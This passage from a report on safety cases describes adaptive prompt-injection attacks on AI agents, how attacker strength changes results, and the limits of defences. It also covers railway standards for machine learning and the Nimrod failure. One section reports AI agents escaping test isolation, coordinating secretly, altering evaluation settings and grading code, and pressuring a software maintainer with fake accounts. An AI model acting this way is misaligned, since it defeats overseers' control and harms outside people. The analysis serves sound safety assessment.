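By late 2026, the attacks from these contests had become much less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of them work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic announced in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but did worse when it came through tools and outside content.

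Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a new attacker to check whether these models had really become secure. For each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents in eight teams searched for an injection that worked. They could see one another's best attempts and post notes on a shared whiteboard, and had up to 320 queries between them. They tried to make the target call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request, so the target could not resist the attack merely by recognising a dangerous action.

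The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.

| Model used by the attackers | Against Gemini 3.6 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 queries | 87% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | 89% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | 97% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries | 99% | 34% |

A tester with only Gemini 3.8 Flash would have seen no failures in 100 scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on Argon's failure rate would have been about 3%. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of queries, so the 3% bound was valid only for the weaker attacker.

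The usual check on a red team's ability, having it first attack a system with known weaknesses, would not have caught the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have passed easily, since it broke 89% of the scenarios against the older model. Yet its failure against Argon did not show whether a stronger attacker would also fail.

The experiment also confirmed that attackers benefit from remembering what works. Kurakin and colleagues used Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list of strategies. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios when the list stayed empty, but in only 5% when the attackers could add each successful strategy and use it in later scenarios. A tester who treated the 100 scenarios as independent trials would have missed most of this risk.

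These figures are for the models without the filters and other outside defences that Google normally adds. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 queries per scenario. Kurakin and colleagues did not try their strongest attacker against Argon with its full defences, so the rate for that system could be much lower than 34%.

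### What a test result can support

A company could try to use the same clean test report to support three different claims about its agent.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Use in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks in this set succeed at an average rate of x% | The attacks, the exact system tested, reliable scoring and the number of truly different attacks | As a record of the test and a check after each change |
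| An attacker of a stated class needs at least a stated effort | Adaptive attacks by people or programs at least as capable as that class, with results at each level of effort | As an inductive step, valid for a limited period |
| No working attack exists | A proof or design analysis that covers every possible input | Only for a narrow property that the design enforces |

The average rate is the easiest to establish. It is mainly useful for comparing versions. If a new model fails on attacks that the old one resisted, the company knows that something has got worse. The rate provides little evidence of how well the model will resist new attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) retested ten defences with a cheap adaptive attacker and found that PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on one model but let through 28% of the adaptive ones.

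Developers already describe their aims in terms of the effort an attacker needs. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune to injection and that its goal was to make attacks harder and costlier. Clymer and colleagues' model can convert a figure for that effort into an estimate of risk, but the figure must refer to a specific kind of attacker. A company could test its system against, for example, an outsider with a public model, 150 queries and no view of the filter's scores, but it would also have to justify its belief that real attackers will be no better equipped.

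That belief can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. The results for Argon suggest that a safety case should require revalidation when a much better attacking model becomes available, not only when the company changes its own system. A fixed review date would also help, since a company may not hear about a private attack tool right away.

Testing cannot establish that no attack exists. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed attack is informative only if the attempt was competent. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an automated attacker, but in most set-ups the attacker never received a signal that would help it improve. The paper therefore does not report the lack of successes as evidence of robustness.

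A proof is more realistic for a small part of the system, such as the guard that refuses payments to unapproved accounts. It would support a claim that no injected text can cause such a payment, as long as the agent cannot change the list of approved accounts or reach the bank by another route. It would not show that the agent always pays the right supplier the right amount.

### When the agent causes the harm

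In all these experiments, the danger comes from an outsider who manipulates the agent. In July 2026, two cyber evaluations showed that an agent can also cause harm through how it chooses to carry out its task.

In one incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. In the other incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute was testing, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted.

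These incidents show that the test itself needs a safety argument. To support the claim that the agent cannot affect anything outside the test, the tester has to check network connections and permissions, use capable agents to try to escape, and keep logs that the agents cannot alter. The two cases would have needed different arguments. OpenAI relied on isolation, which failed. The institute's test, according to Anthropic's assessment, ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so any containment would have had to come from limits on what the model could do online and from people ready to stop it.

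A breach of containment can also make test results unreliable. In an account quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI disclosed that five agents had changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent that has seen the grading code may score well because it knows how it will be graded. Containment is therefore a side-claim that the test evidence depends on, as well as a protection for outsiders. If containment fails, the company may have to discard test results it had already used elsewhere in its safety case.

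The message board is a reason to doubt estimates based on testing agents one at a time. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers a shared whiteboard because cooperation helps a search, but OpenAI's agents found a way to share information without permission. A company that runs hundreds of copies of an agent would need to test what the copies can do together, or show that they cannot communicate.

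Later results show how much the choice of test still matters. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and the newer Astra never did. In independent evaluations, however, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. Shortly after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also advised readers to consider the model's awareness of being tested.

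### The case for bounded confidence

If no test can show that an agent is secure, a company might accept that attacks will sometimes succeed and try to limit the damage. It would give the agent only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, and fix weaknesses quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is an agreement among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its ten principles for managing agents include restricted permissions, checks during operation, and the ability to interrupt an agent.

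A separate control on the agent's actions makes the safety argument less dependent on the model. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts to hijack a purchasing agent, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one hijack is 63%. If the control stops 99% of the bad payments that a hijacked agent tries to make, the chance of at least one loss falls to about 1%.

Some experiments support placing defences outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to try to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. *AutoDojo* also found that some defences built into the system's design, outside the model, still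 gave protection under adaptive attack.

Layered defences can discourage attackers even when they do not stop everyone. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% completed the introductory task, but only 34% solved the final scenario, which had several defensive steps. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the layers may not explain the whole gap.

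The main objection is that attackers will also adapt to the controls. In the purchasing example, the reduction to 1% assumes that the control stops payments caused by successful attacks as reliably as it stops any others. If the attacker finds wordings that fool the agent and also get past the control half the time, the chance of at least one loss rises to 39%. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more model-based filters did not solve the problem, because their attacks could get past both the agent and the filters at once. They still thought filters were worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

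Filters also block legitimate work. On AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks without a defence and only 39% with PIGuard. A company whose agent is blocked this often will be tempted to loosen the filter, and if it does, the earlier test results will no longer apply.

Controls outside the model deserve more confidence when they do not need to recognise an attack. Some designs make the agent choose all its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so an instruction hidden in that material cannot add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But the designs suit only some tasks. An agent that has to read an invoice before deciding whom to pay cannot choose all its actions in advance. *AutoDojo* found that attacks were considerably more successful when the user's request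 left details open, and people often use an agent so that they can leave details open.

Monitoring has a similar limit. The attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' study often caused harm while the agent gave its user a normal-looking answer, so a person who reads only the answers would miss the harm. Logs of the agent's tool calls would show more, but they can be long, and a model used to read them becomes another target. A rule that blocks any payment above a set amount is easier to defend, but an attacker can get around it by sending several smaller invoices unless the rule also limits the total.

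Rapid repair works best against attacks that many people copy. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. Blocking their common template could have stopped them all. Google uses human red teams and other programmes to look continuously for new injections, so that it can update its defences before attackers use those injections. Repair can also close a weakness in a product already in use. Microsoft patched a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, described in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), that could have exposed private data through a crafted email without the user clicking on anything.

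However, fixing the weakness behind one attack does not necessarily make the next attack harder. In Nasr and colleagues' study, models trained on known attacks still failed against new ones. A repair also comes too late if the agent has already made an irreversible payment or leaked a password. The argument from rapid repair is therefore strongest where the company can detect the attack and reverse the action, or where an independent limit keeps losses tolerable until the repair is ready.

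A company that relies on a control outside the model should test it against an attacker who knows how it works, but such tests are still scarce. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tried an adaptive attack on one such control, and the attack's success rate stayed low, at 2.6% compared with 4.2% before. The experiment was small (n = 3) and left stronger attackers and other designs of this kind to future work.

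## Machine learning in European railways: the software standard and the driverless train

RobotCorp chose its own target of 1 in 10,000, and the AI developers chose their own thresholds for severe harm. A European railway has much less freedom. Its engineers follow standards that limit how often a safety function may fail and prescribe how to develop its software, and an independent assessor checks their work before the system enters service. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standardisation, wrote these standards for conventional software and has not yet found a way to fit in machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples.

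### How a railway accepts a safety case

The standard EN 50126 covers the whole life of a railway system, from the first concept to disposal. Engineers use it to manage reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, but it contains no targets for particular applications and no approval procedure (iTeh Standards, 2024). EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and sets out what their safety cases must contain. EN 50716 covers software, both in signalling and on board trains.

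Under the 2018 edition of EN 50129, a safety case has six parts: a definition of the system, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical safety report, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. The technical safety report contains most of the argument, explaining why the system works correctly and what happens when part of it fails. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition published in May, keeps this report. It also distinguishes generic safety cases, for a product or a class of uses, from the specific case for one installation. A railway in one country can accept a generic approval from another, but still has to justify its own installation. The generic case serves the same purpose as the component safety case that RobotCorp lacked.

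An assessor independent of the developer examines the software and reports on it. If the developer used one of the combinations of techniques that EN 50716 approves, the assessor must accept that choice and check only that the developer applied it correctly. If the developer used something else, the assessor may accept it only with a justification.

EU Regulation 402/2013 adds another check when a railway makes a significant change to its technology, operations or organisation. The company proposing the change has to show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has already proved safe, or estimating the risk explicitly and comparing it with a criterion. An independent assessment body then reviews how the company identified the hazards and judged the risks.

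Codes of practice and comparisons both depend on experience. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight current and former British rail workers. Those who had worked on new lines described following guidelines from earlier routes, which the industry updates after incidents. This works well when a new line resembles the old ones, but there are no earlier routes to learn from when a neural network replaces the driver.

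### What the integrity levels demand

Each safety integrity level corresponds to a range of tolerable rates of dangerous failure. If a function fails at a constant rate, the rule of three works with hours in place of trials, so demonstrating a rate of r per hour takes about 3/r hours without a failure. The table applies this rule to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Time for one train running day and night |
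|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years |

Even 1,000 trains would need 34 years to demonstrate the least demanding rate in SIL 4, and nobody could change the software during that time.

Rail engineers, like those who certify aircraft, don't rely on such a test. They calculate a hardware failure rate from the known failure rates of the parts. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are mistakes made in specifying or writing it. The assessor accepts SIL 4 software because the developer used methods that experts trust to leave very few such mistakes. If those methods don't work for a neural network, the developer can't instead run the train until the figures are good enough.

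### How the software standard rates machine learning

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, rates techniques for each integrity level and for Basic Integrity, a category below SIL 1. Table A.3 of the standard lists techniques for software architecture, including these five:

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
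| Backward recovery (returning to an earlier state after a fault) | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Diverse programming (several different programs for one task) | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety bag (a separate monitor that blocks unsafe actions) | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Fully defined external interface | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |

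A "not recommended" rating still allows a developer to use machine learning at any level after recording the reasons in the quality assurance plan. Backward recovery, a fairly ordinary technique, has the same rating.

The rules for testing are the greater obstacle. At every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, each approved combination of techniques for testing a software component includes test coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. SIL 3 and 4 also require dynamic testing, in which engineers run the program, and either formal proof or static analysis, in which they examine the code without running it. But CENELEC acknowledges that nobody can know what coverage the tests of a trained network achieve, and that static analysis cannot make up for this. A neural network's code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and a single picture may exercise nearly all of it. The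 network's response to the next picture depends on millions of learned numbers, which test coverage does not measure.

Machine learning also removes traceability, which is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. In conventional software, a requirement such as "apply the brakes if the pressure falls below this value" leads to an item in the design, some lines of code and a test. An assessor can follow this chain in either direction to find a requirement that nobody implemented or code that nobody asked for. In a neural network, an assessor cannot trace "detect a person on the track" to particular numbers.

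An annex to the standard describes four challenges as hard, meaning that engineers can't yet be confident of solving them with techniques that exist or are in development. The training data may leave out situations that occur in practice. Engineers can't analyse the structure of the trained software. They also have difficulty confirming that the network has learned the correct function, because its main advantage is that it generalises to cases nobody specified. The last challenge is adversarial attacks, in which a small change to a picture completely changes how the network classifies it. CENELEC attributes this partly to networks learning statistical correlations and not causes.

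### The 2026 draft amendment

In April 2026 CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment to clear up misunderstandings about these provisions. The draft, in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, adds no technical requirements, leaves machine learning's rating unchanged, and still describes the four challenges as hard. It removes a sentence from 2023 saying that only industries without rigorous software verification were building AI into their products. CENELEC says it has not relaxed the rules because standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical work are still at an early stage.

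The draft's main clarification is that the ratings for architecture apply to software that runs in the railway system, and not directly to support tools or to the production of source code. A neural network that decides whether the track is clear would therefore be "not recommended", but that rating would not directly apply to a language model that writes code for the same train. The distinction makes sense because engineers can trace, review and test the generated code before anyone uses it. But it depends on engineers checking the code as carefully as before when the tool produces far more of it than people used to write, which is the problem RobotCorp's code checks were meant to solve.

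CENELEC's draft also covers cloud-based tools, which may rely on models, data sets or outside services that the supplier updates. It advises users to record the versions of all of these, with the supplier's help if necessary, and to consider keeping local copies. Otherwise an engineer who investigates a fault years later may be unable to reproduce what the tool did.

The enquiry closed on 26 June 2026. Voting in Serbia closed on 5 June, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, *Railway Applications* (ISS, 2025), which lists no result. iTeh Standards forecast publication for April 2027, so the 2023 text still applies.

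### The argument for a driverless regional train

Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, where platform doors and fences keep people out. A regional train on the open network is a harder case because it has to detect obstacles itself. The German research project safe.trAIn set out to build a safety case for a train that does this with machine learning.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the argument on one component, a network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The argument works by elimination. The team lists the known ways machine learning can go wrong, breaks each one into goals for this train, and turns each goal into a requirement that is either met or not. It then collects evidence until all are met. The table gives some of their examples.

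| Concern | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on training images | The people who label images know the guidelines | A knowledge test |
| Wrong labels on training images | Labelling errors make little difference to performance | A comparison of one network trained on accurate labels and one trained on inaccurate labels |
| Artificial images | The network does about as well on real images as on artificial ones | A comparison of scores on both |
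| Lack of robustness | The network scores well enough in each listed condition, such as dust, bad light or rain | Tests on altered images |
| Lack of robustness | Attacks on the network can be left out | A written argument that experts approve |

The score is the area that both the network and the correct answer mark as track, divided by the area that either marks. If the network marks 900 pixels, the true track covers 1,000 and they share 800, the score is 800/1,100, or 0.73. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the passing scores for experts to set, and do not claim that these tests alone would be enough.

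In a CAE diagram, this would be a decomposition step with the side-claim that the list of concerns is complete. The team can add newly discovered concerns and also searches for unknown weaknesses, but it cannot show that nothing is missing. The argument also needs a step linking the score to the hazard, because a network could have an excellent average score and still fail on the few images in which the track matters most. Without that step, an assessor has no failure rate to compare with an integrity level.

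Schnitzer and colleagues left out adversarial attacks because, according to the project's risk analysis, it was very unlikely that anyone would design an image to fool the train. They also doubted that hardening the network would help much. Attacks are therefore a residual doubt in this safety case. The judgement seems reasonable for a track detector, since someone who wants to cause a collision can already put an object on the line without knowing anything about neural networks, and an attack on the network would add little to that risk.

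The project also had to plan for software updates. Railways usually go months or years between updates to safety-critical software, because each new assessment takes a long time. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect a neural network to need frequent retraining as trains meet unfamiliar situations, their surroundings change or legislators add new tests. In their process, engineers test the new network alone, then with the rest of the software in simulation, then on the real hardware and finally on the track. There it first runs in shadow mode, where engineers record its output but it does not control the train. An independent assessor reviews the updated safety case before the train goes into operation.

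The maintenance rules in EN 50716, which cover even minor changes, make this cycle slow. The supplier must decide whether a change is major or minor before starting work, and from SIL 1 upwards the assessor evaluates that decision. The supplier then analyses the effect on hardware, software, people and the environment, and revalidates as much of the system as the integrity level requires. With conventional code, engineers can often limit this work to the components the change affects. Retraining a neural network can alter every parameter, so it is much harder to show that any part of its behaviour has stayed the same. Zeller and colleagues hope to save time by automating many of the stages, but they describe much of that automation as an open challenge, including deriving test scenarios from a description of the train's operating limits.

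In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, a later paper on the project's lessons, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) write that the new challenge is to link machine learning techniques to the railway's approval process in a practical way. The project produced a strategy for arguing that AI-based obstacle detection is safe. They describe the strategy as a foundation, and it is still far from getting a train approved.

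### A failure rate for driverless freight trains

Of the three ways to accept risk under Regulation 402/2013, explicit risk estimation is the most realistic for a driverless train that uses machine learning. CENELEC observes that no generally recognised good practice for verifying machine learning has emerged, so there is no suitable code of practice to follow. Closed metros are too different to serve as a comparison, because they don't have to deal with unexpected obstacles.

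In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) estimated the risk that the system on a driverless freight train travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, on the grounds that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

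The design relies on redundant obstacle detection. Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train carries three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. A collision hazard arises only if all six channels miss the same obstacle.

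Suppose each channel misses 4% of obstacles, which is in line with published results, and the misses are independent. Then

one module misses: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

all three modules miss: 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

The researchers assume that the train meets an obstacle, or has to work with degraded images, twice in 24 hours. The hazard rate is therefore

2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the limit. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 1,000 times worse than the limit. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs. Components that each miss one obstacle in 25 therefore appear to make a system good enough for SIL 3. The whole improvement comes from multiplying the probabilities.

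The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test this by showing both channels of a module the same images and finding which pixels were essential to each channel's answer. A standard statistical test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, engineers retrain the network or change its structure. However, two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same obstacle. A grey object on grey ballast at dusk may have neither the edges one channel needs nor the texture the other has learned to recognise.

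A small shared weakness would be enough to spoil the result. Let c be the probability that all six channels miss an obstacle for a common reason. To stay within the limit,

2/24 × c ≤ 10⁻⁷, so c ≤ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

If one obstacle in 1,000 fell into a shared blind spot, the hazard rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, over 800 times the limit, however well the channels detected other obstacles. By the rule of three, showing that c is small enough would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a shared miss. At two encounters a day, that is 3,400 years, the same as the figure for SIL 3 in the table above. Assuming that the channels fail independently avoids this test, but someone still has to justify the assumption.

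Engineers can collect test images much faster than a train meets obstacles, so 2.5 million cases may be feasible, but the images would have to represent the obstacles that trains meet. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest a statistical test for types of obstacle that the network has not learned. The test groups images that the network treats alike into classes, then draws images at random from a large database until any further class of a given frequency would very probably have appeared. This can reveal a type of obstacle that is rare in the database, but not one that nobody has photographed.

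A further problem is that EN 50129 gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. Two programs with the same mistake fail together, unlike two power supplies, which usually fail at different times for unrelated reasons. EN 50716 highly recommends diverse programming at SIL 3 and 4 to reduce mistakes, but this recommendation does not justify multiplying failure rates. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify their system under the existing rail standards alone, and propose using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. That standard sets no numerical targets for integrity levels, so the applicant would also have to persuade the assessor that 10⁻⁷ is the right limit.

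### A conventional program that checks the network

Another approach does not require knowing how often the network is wrong. The network only proposes an answer, and a conventional program called the safety controller decides whether the train may rely on it. Henon (2025) presented this approach in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* for the International Union of Railways, which had commissioned the safety company CLEARSY to study it.

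The network looks at an image from one camera and proposes where the clear track runs. The controller takes an image from a second camera and searches for rails along the proposed lines. It checks that the lines are 1,435 millimetres apart, the standard gauge, and that they curve and slope only as much as real track can. It then calculates how far the verified track extends. If the check fails, the distance is zero and the train may not continue.

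The safety argument has to show that the reported distance is never longer than the real clear distance. This depends on four sub-claims: a path that passes the check is really clear, the formula for the distance is correct, the program implements the formula correctly, and the hardware runs the program correctly. Engineers can support the last three by conventional means. None of the four requires the network to be accurate. The demonstration network was trained on only 650 images from a train simulation game and reached about 90% accuracy. A better network would reduce unnecessary stops but would not change the safety argument.

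CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) presents this as a way to use AI in critical functions while meeting the highest safety standards. EN 50716 recommends a safety bag at every integrity level, so it allows this approach. The controller is also the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby advise. It is simple because checking a proposed path is easier than finding one.

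The safety argument's weak point is the sub-claim that a path which passes the controller's check is clear. Henon supports this by arguing that only clear track can look like two parallel lines at the correct spacing in front of a train. But the controller checks only the rails, not the space around them. It could miss a low object that hides neither rail, a branch hanging above the track, or a person about to step onto it. The rails can also look normal where water has washed away the ground beneath them. At a junction, correct geometry doesn't show which track the train will take. Henon notes that the method needs extra detail where there are several tracks, and that the demonstration's cameras were inaccurate at a distance, which matters because a heavy train can need a kilometre to stop. The study was a proof of concept, and a real system would combine several kinds of sensor.

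### A failed check on the Cambrian line

The controller uses its own camera because it could repeat the network's mistake if it relied only on the network's interpretation of the scene. A conventional signalling system in Wales had a check with this fault, and the railway had approved it.

On 20 October 2017 a driver on the Cambrian Coast line reported a problem with the cab display. Signallers then discovered that their system was not sending temporary speed restrictions to several trains. Nobody was hurt, but one train had passed over a level crossing at about 80 kilometres per hour, although a restriction of 30 was in force to give people on the crossing enough warning.

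Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2019 that a signalling computer had restarted automatically the evening before the incident without loading the restrictions, although a screen in the control centre showed them as loaded. The European standards required an independent check that the data had loaded. The supplier intended the signallers to make this check by looking at the screen, so they depended on the system they were supposed to be checking. The investigators also found that the safety justification had a non-standard format and drew on documents from another project, which never entered service.

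The Cambrian fault involved no machine learning and no attacker. The standards were written for this kind of software, yet its safety case relied on a false side-claim, that the screen showed what the system would send to the trains. Supporters of machine learning can fairly point out that conventional approval is an imperfect benchmark. The comparison only partly supports their case, because once engineers knew about the fault, they could write a precise requirement for detecting it, and trace and test the correction. If they retrained a network to recognise an obstacle it had missed, they could test it on similar images but could not show that they had removed the cause.

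### What is different about an agent

A track detector and an agent share four problems: incomplete training data, a structure that engineers can't analyse, the loss of traceability, and the difficulty of confirming what the system has learned. An agent has further problems because of what it does and what it reads.

An obstacle detector has one main dangerous output, a report that the track is clear when it is not. Engineers can define this error, count it and use it in a calculation. An agent with several tools can cause harm through combinations of actions that nobody listed in advance, so there may be no single error to count. A conventional program can check for only some of these harms. It could verify that an agent's maintenance plan never puts a train and a work crew on the same track at the same time, but not that the agent postponed the right repair.

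An agent's inputs are also harder to define than a camera's. EN 50716 makes a fully defined external interface mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. For a camera, engineers can specify the image size and the range of values for each pixel. They can specify the format of an email too, but text that fits the format may still contain a prompt injection. Both systems are open to adversarial attacks, but safe.trAIn's reason for leaving them out would not apply to an agent that reads messages from outside, because an attacker could send thousands of them from another country at almost no cost. The 2026 edition of EN 50129 has more guidance on cybersecurity, but CENELEC leaves the security requirements to other standards, so the safety case would have to show that the safety and security evidence fit together.

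Attackers also undermine redundancy. Fog may blind several cameras at once, but an attacker can search for one image that defeats all six channels. Someone attacking a pair of agents will likewise look for a message that fools both, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

Finally, a railway that owns its obstacle detector can decide when to retrain it and keep the assessed version in service until the new one is ready. If its agent runs on a supplier's model, the railway, like RobotCorp, loses the approved version when the supplier retires it. The railway would then have to stop using the agent unless the assessor had already accepted the replacement.

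## UK defence: from the Nimrod safety case to the rules for AI

In 2005 the Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. Its flaws were worse than those behind the Cambrian line fault, which injured nobody. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe low in the fuselage. The crew could not get to the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

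### How the Nimrod case failed

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, available as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts of the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team wrote the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

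BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some were in both groups, including the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230, listed as H73 in the log. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team signed off the reports without reading them carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off the work, without reading any of the reports.

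Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even if no such fire had occurred, the record would have been weak evidence. By the formula n / (n + m), 30 years without a given kind of accident give only an even chance of 30 more if nothing else is known. Other facts were known about the Nimrod, and most of them suggested a higher risk. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the RAF had flown the fleet harder since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

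He also blamed the ministry's priorities. From 1998 the ministry went through years of cuts and reorganisation. The branch that supported aircraft in service had to reduce its costs by 20% in five years, so nobody involved in the safety case had much to gain from finding a problem that was expensive to fix.

### The reforms

The review listed a dozen general faults in military safety cases, and Haddon-Cave (2017) repeated them for nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they described the original design of old aircraft while ignoring their actual condition. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. At RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, few people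 knew that the safety case existed.

Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms after Piper Alpha, heard similar complaints about the railways when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash. One witness told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to stop outsourcing safety cases and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case and one risk register. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and define them as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", meaning as low as reasonably practicable. The new name was meant to discourage authors from assuming that the aircraft was safe.

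In his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority. The new name for safety cases did not last. That authority, the Military Aviation Authority, now issues a manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, that uses the term "air system safety cases" but devotes a chapter to the pitfalls of the Nimrod case. The 2023 defence standard also still defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe, a definition Haddon-Cave wanted to replace.

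### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is at fault. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examined safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing them for the United States. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. This confirmation bias leads to bad arguments because a determined author can argue that even a dangerous system is safe.

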